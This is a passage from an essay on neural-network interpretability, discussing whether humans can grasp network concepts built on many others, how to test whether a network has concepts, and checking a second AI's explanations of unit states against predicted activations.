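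People can also make a long description manageable by learning intermediate concepts, as students of physics do. But a concept that rested on 10,000 others, each of which took a week to learn, would take about 190 years. Deutsch could fairly say that a longer life would solve this problem, so the concept isn't ungraspable in principle, but that makes little difference to anyone who has to supervise the network now.

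Defining a state doesn't settle whether it is a concept for the network either. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants. Researchers have to rely mostly on behaviour with them, but they can alter a network's state and see how its behaviour changes.

People might ask a second AI system to explain a unit's puzzling state in words. They would then be like Davidson's English speakers, who have only the Saturnians' word for what the Plutonians are saying, except that they could check the explanation. They could use it to predict which new inputs will activate the unit, then run the network on those inputs.
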